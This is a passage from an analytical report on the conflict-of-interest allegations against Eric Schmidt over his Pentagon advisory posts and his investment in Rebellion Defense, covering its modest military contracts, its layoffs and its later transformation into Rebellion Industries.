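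The form's 38 pages mainly show that Schmidt was very rich and had many investments. The length may also simply reflect thorough reporting, though people who cite it sometimes treat it as a sign of something wrong. The form may not mention Rebellion, because Winters dates it to when Schmidt joined the commission, before the company existed. If that date is right, Rebellion could appear only in a later form or an update.

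Through a separate FOIA request, the Tech Transparency Project obtained emails showing a different possible breach of the rules. In September 2019, an employee of Schmidt Futures asked the NSCAI's staff to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity," and a research director at the commission agreed to help. Special government employees are not allowed to have staff do private work for them on official time, so the request could have broken that rule. But the emails do not show what the staff recommended or how long they spent on it, and they do not concern Rebellion.

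### Warren's letter

Warren wrote to Austin on December 13, 2022, after the CNBC and Protocol reports. She said Schmidt had a "clear conflict of interest" because the NSCAI's recommendations could direct money to him and his business partners, who had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. She also mentioned an Air Force contract for Rebellion and suggested that the Pentagon might not have enforced its own ethics rules.

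Warren's accusation mixes the legal and everyday meanings of "conflict of interest". She described section 208 and its criminal penalties, but her main example was the recommendation to spend more on AI, which is probably too broad for that section to apply. Her letter does not identify a contract or other particular matter in which Schmidt took part.

Warren asked whether Schmidt or any other member of the two bodies had received a waiver, and whether anyone had asked members to sell investments. She also asked whether the Pentagon had required any advisers to recuse themselves, and whether it had received information about Innovation Endeavors' investments in current or prospective defense contractors. Finally, she asked about any complaints besides Roma Laster's. She requested answers by January 17, 2023.

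Full answers from the Pentagon would have settled much of the argument about the DIB. They might have settled less about the NSCAI, an independent commission set up by Congress that had closed more than a year earlier. The Pentagon did not necessarily have the commissioners' disclosures or know what they had discussed.

Warren also promoted the Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act, a bill that would require agencies to post ethics and recusal information about advisory committee members and put special government employees under the same ethics laws as other federal employees. The posting requirement would have addressed the secrecy directly, but the change in ethics laws would have done less to limit Schmidt's general advice, because section 208 already applied to him and regular employees may also work on broad policy that affects their investments.

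On January 30, 2021, about four months after Schmidt left the DIB, Austin ordered a "zero-based review" of the Pentagon's advisory boards. He suspended dozens of boards and dismissed hundreds of their members, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO’s Conflicts of Interest* (2022). The review covered the whole system of boards and was not an investigation of Schmidt. Warren had urged Austin to use it to make sure that board members followed the ethics rules. The last question in the December 2022 letter was whether the completed review had changed any policy, oversight procedure or guidance.

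Section 208 has hardly changed. Congress last amended it in December 2022 to update references to other laws, according to a copy the Government Publishing Office certified in September 2025. An adviser in Schmidt's position would still have to stay out of a particular matter or get a waiver, but could still give broad advice that made their investments more valuable.

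## Whether policy and contracts moved in Rebellion's favour

Schmidt's advice helped create some of Rebellion's customers, but they bought little from the company. Its known military sales were small both while he held his advisory posts and afterward.

### From recommendations to money

The NSCAI wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on AI research. Even one thousandth of that, $32 million, would have been almost six times the value of Rebellion's public military contracts in 2022.

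But little of the money was for the kind of work Rebellion did, because the commission's target was for research outside defense. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend more on AI. That was much closer to Rebellion's business, though large contractors and other start-ups would have wanted that money too.

The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren cites a far smaller response, the $75 million that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill added for carrying out the commission's recommendations. The two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, so the figure is evidence that senators took the commission seriously, but not of what the government spent. Contracting experts told Vox that a company would need about $100 million of government work over time to justify a valuation like Rebellion's, so even the whole $75 million would not have been enough.

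By May 2020, the Pentagon had adopted few of the recommendations Schmidt helped produce. Mac Thornberry told The New York Times that month that he was sure Schmidt would be frustrated, and that in government "you can't just snap your fingers and make it happen." Schmidt agreed that progress was slow. Some of his ideas were never likely to succeed. For example, Ash Carter's former chief of staff recalled Schmidt saying that the Pentagon would be better off if it hired only engineers for a year. These accounts predate the NSCAI's final report, so they mostly concern his work on the DIB.

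Two efforts that Schmidt supported became funded programs: Project Maven and an AI center that the Pentagon backed in 2018, almost certainly the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The Times credits him with helping to create the center.

Maven and the Pentagon's AI center both later paid Rebellion for work, which is the closest connection between Schmidt's advice and the company's income. But he gave that advice a year or more before Rebellion existed, so he can't have given it to help the company. He may have known better than most investors which parts of the Pentagon would soon be buying AI. However, both were obvious customers for anyone selling AI to the military, and Chris Lynch, who came straight from the Pentagon, hardly needed Schmidt to identify them.

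### What the military bought

In 2020 the Air Force gave Rebellion a contract under its Advanced Battle Management System, a program to link aircraft, satellites and other sensors so that commanders can share data quickly. Press reports described the contract as worth up to $950 million, the largest figure connected with the company.

That number is a ceiling, the most the Air Force could order under the contract. Dozens of other companies received contracts with the same ceiling, and each had to compete for individual orders. A company that won no orders would earn next to nothing. Because the Air Force gave contracts to so many companies, Rebellion's selection is weak evidence of favoritism. An adviser's help would have mattered more later, when the Air Force chose which companies got orders.

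The awards with a known value were much smaller. Vox gives sums for four awards, and company announcements describe several later ones without stating their value.

| Date | Customer | Work | Reported sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Project Maven (subcontract) | Analyzing captured material, such as data from enemy fighters' phones | $700,000 | Vox |
| By December 2022 | A project related to Maven | Coloring satellite images so that AI can label them more easily | $650,000 | Vox |
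| By December 2022 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Similar work on images | $600,000 | Vox |
| By December 2022 | US Special Operations Command (subcontract) | Modernizing surveillance systems | $633,600 | Vox |
| March 2023 | British Ministry of Defence | Extracting and analyzing data | Not given | Rebellion Defense |
| February 2024 | US Navy, Project Overmatch (subcontract) | Custom software for a network that shares battlefield data | Not given | Rebellion Defense |
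| March 2024, expanded April 2025 | US Navy, combat systems office | Recognizing and tracking targets | Not given | Rebellion Defense |

The four known sums total about $2.6 million. Three of them, worth $1.95 million, were for Maven, related work and the AI center, the programs Schmidt had supported.

None of the three suggests that Rebellion had much power over its customers. The company pledged five to six times as much in resources to the Maven subcontract as the work would pay, hoping that other agencies would then buy its products. Former employees said that its developers were frustrated with the terms and with how much data they could use, and that Rebellion gave up the work. A former senior Pentagon official told Vox that the AI center's experiment failed and that the Pentagon ended the contract. Rebellion disputed this but would not go into detail. Schmidt's closeness to the center's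 first director, Jack Shanahan, did not keep the contract going, whether or not it helped Rebellion get it.

Two of the four awards were subcontracts, so anyone who wanted to steer that work to Rebellion would have had to influence the main contractor as well as the Pentagon. Rebellion had a small part in the Special Operations contract. Jack Poulson of Tech Inquiry, usually a critic of such companies, told Vox that Rebellion was "far from the most interesting player."

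Vox counted only about $5.5 million in public US military contracts for Rebellion in all of 2022. BigBear, an AI company with similar funding, had roughly $16 million in government obligations that year, and Two Six Technologies, another software company, had about $105 million. Rebellion replied that it had "paying customers across all of our products" and was growing rapidly, but did not name them.

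Rebellion's sales may have been higher than $5.5 million, because a count of public military contracts leaves out classified work. Rebellion said it also served intelligence agencies and allied governments. But classified sales would have to be very large to change the conclusion, and sales that large would make the layoffs that soon followed hard to explain.

The products may be the main reason for the weak sales. Two of the seven former employees who spoke anonymously to Vox said the products were not ready for the market. Three said Nova, a cybersecurity product, did work, and the Air Force, Special Operations Command and the Naval Postgraduate School had bought licenses for it. Two said the military was not using any Rebellion product in field operations, which the company disputed. A former engineer claimed the company didn't "really have any AI products," while a spokesperson called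 its technology "proven." The contract figures fit the former employees' account better than the company's, though people who have left an unhappy workplace may judge it harshly.

### Layoffs and a new business under the old name

In 2023, after failing to win a major military contract, Rebellion laid off 90 employees and closed its British operations, according to a summary of a Forbes article by the news aggregator Best of AI. The company had received $7.2 million from publicly listed contracts that year and had spent $430,000 lobbying the federal government about AI. Few customers had taken up Nova, and many of the company's agreements with government agencies were free trials that the agencies did not continue.

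Lynch had left earlier in the year, accused of overstating the company's financial prospects and failing to win important contracts, though he remained one of its largest shareholders. Rebellion, however, reported that the annual value of its contracts had risen by 50 percent, and an anonymous investor said it had enough money for "multiple years" at its current size. Both claims are compatible with the layoffs, since sales of a few million dollars can grow by half and still fall far short of paying for the roughly 300 people Rebellion employed in September 2022.

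Neither of Schmidt's American posts gave him a role in British defense purchases, but the British ministry, which had already used Rebellion, gave it a follow-on contract. The company had its own connections in Britain through Oliver Lewis, one of its founders. This suggests that Rebellion could get a ministry to consider it, and later win a second contract, without help from a chairman of the DIB or the NSCAI.

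The Navy work supports the same conclusion. Rebellion joined Project Overmatch in February 2024, more than two years after the NSCAI closed, as a subcontractor to the engineering firm Fuse. In March 2024 the Navy office responsible for ships' combat systems chose Rebellion, through what the company called a competitive process, to improve software that recognizes targets. When the office expanded the contract in April 2025, Rebellion, which by then had about 100 employees, called the expansion its third Navy contract win in a year. Its software for this work was Iris, which it had promoted since its first pitches to investors.

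A few months later the business changed almost completely. In December 2025 Rebellion Defense revised its website, describing itself as "an old name given new meaning" and a "newly-formed alliance" of defense veterans, AI academics and engineers who had worked on Aegis, the Navy's missile-defense system. By January 2026 it was advertising a small radar called Argus and a system called Prism for combining data from different sensors. It had kept Iris as the console for using both.

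It is not clear how Shu Chowdhury's Rebellion Industries is related to Rebellion Defense. The word "alliance" suggests a merger, but Remote First Jobs' *About Rebellion Industries*, a job-directory profile, dates the founding to 2025 and gives a staff of 11 to 50, which fits a new company better. The web address and the Iris name show that at least some of the old business carried over. Neither the website nor the directory explains whether Chowdhury's group bought Rebellion Defense, merged with it or took over only its name and software. Neither lists investors, so it is also unclear whether Schmidt still has a stake.

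In its latest known deal, the new company is buying military technology. The South Korean manufacturer Hanwha Systems agreed in November 2026 to supply it with short-range radars under a pilot contract, according to Fox and Lion's *Hanwha Systems to export short-range AESA radar to U.S. firm Rebellion Industries* (2026). Rebellion will combine the radars with its own software to detect drones, first at civilian sites such as oil refineries, data centers and stadiums. The two companies also hope to sell the system to the military.

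### Influence and incentive

Rebellion sold less than would be expected if Schmidt had used his posts to steer large purchases to it. In 2022 its public contracts were worth about a third of BigBear's, although the two companies had similar funding. That year is also the most favorable one for the critics' case, because the military buys slowly and contacts made while Schmidt was in office could have taken a year or more to produce a contract.

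Still, low sales do not rule out help. An adviser can get a company a meeting it didn't deserve, and the company can still fail to win a contract. If the former employees were right about the products, Rebellion might have sold even less without its connections. Measuring the effect of Schmidt's posts would require comparing Rebellion with a similar company that had similar founders but no tie to him, and no such company exists.

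The reporting on individual contracts is more direct evidence. Vox obtained an unpublished contract and interviewed harsh critics of Rebellion, one of whom compared it to the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. Yet Vox's article does not describe Schmidt taking part in any award. Former employees would have had little reason to protect him, but most of them probably had no way of knowing what a board member said privately to Pentagon officials.

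The charge that Schmidt's advice could make his holdings more valuable depends on what he stood to gain when he gave it, not on whether sales followed. Likewise, a judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest when hearing its lawsuit against a competitor, even if the shares later become worthless. In 2020 Schmidt told The New York Times that the aim should be for as many companies as possible to supply the military with software, including for intelligence and weapons. That would help Rebellion's competitors as much as Rebellion, but he was on Rebellion's board when he said it.

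An investor's stake can also gain value before the company makes sales. When investors valued Rebellion at $1.15 billion in September 2021, they were paying for sales they expected later. The valuation was about 200 times the value of the public military contracts Rebellion won in 2022. The investors were betting partly that the Pentagon would buy much more AI, as the NSCAI, chaired by Schmidt, had urged the government to do six months earlier.

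No evidence shows that the commission's report raised the price. Axios, as quoted by Vox, attributed the round to "a new mindset among venture capitalists, who long avoided defense startups." Investors who had changed their minds about the whole industry might have paid as much without the report. If Schmidt's firm kept the shares it bought in that round, they would have lost value as the company shrank.
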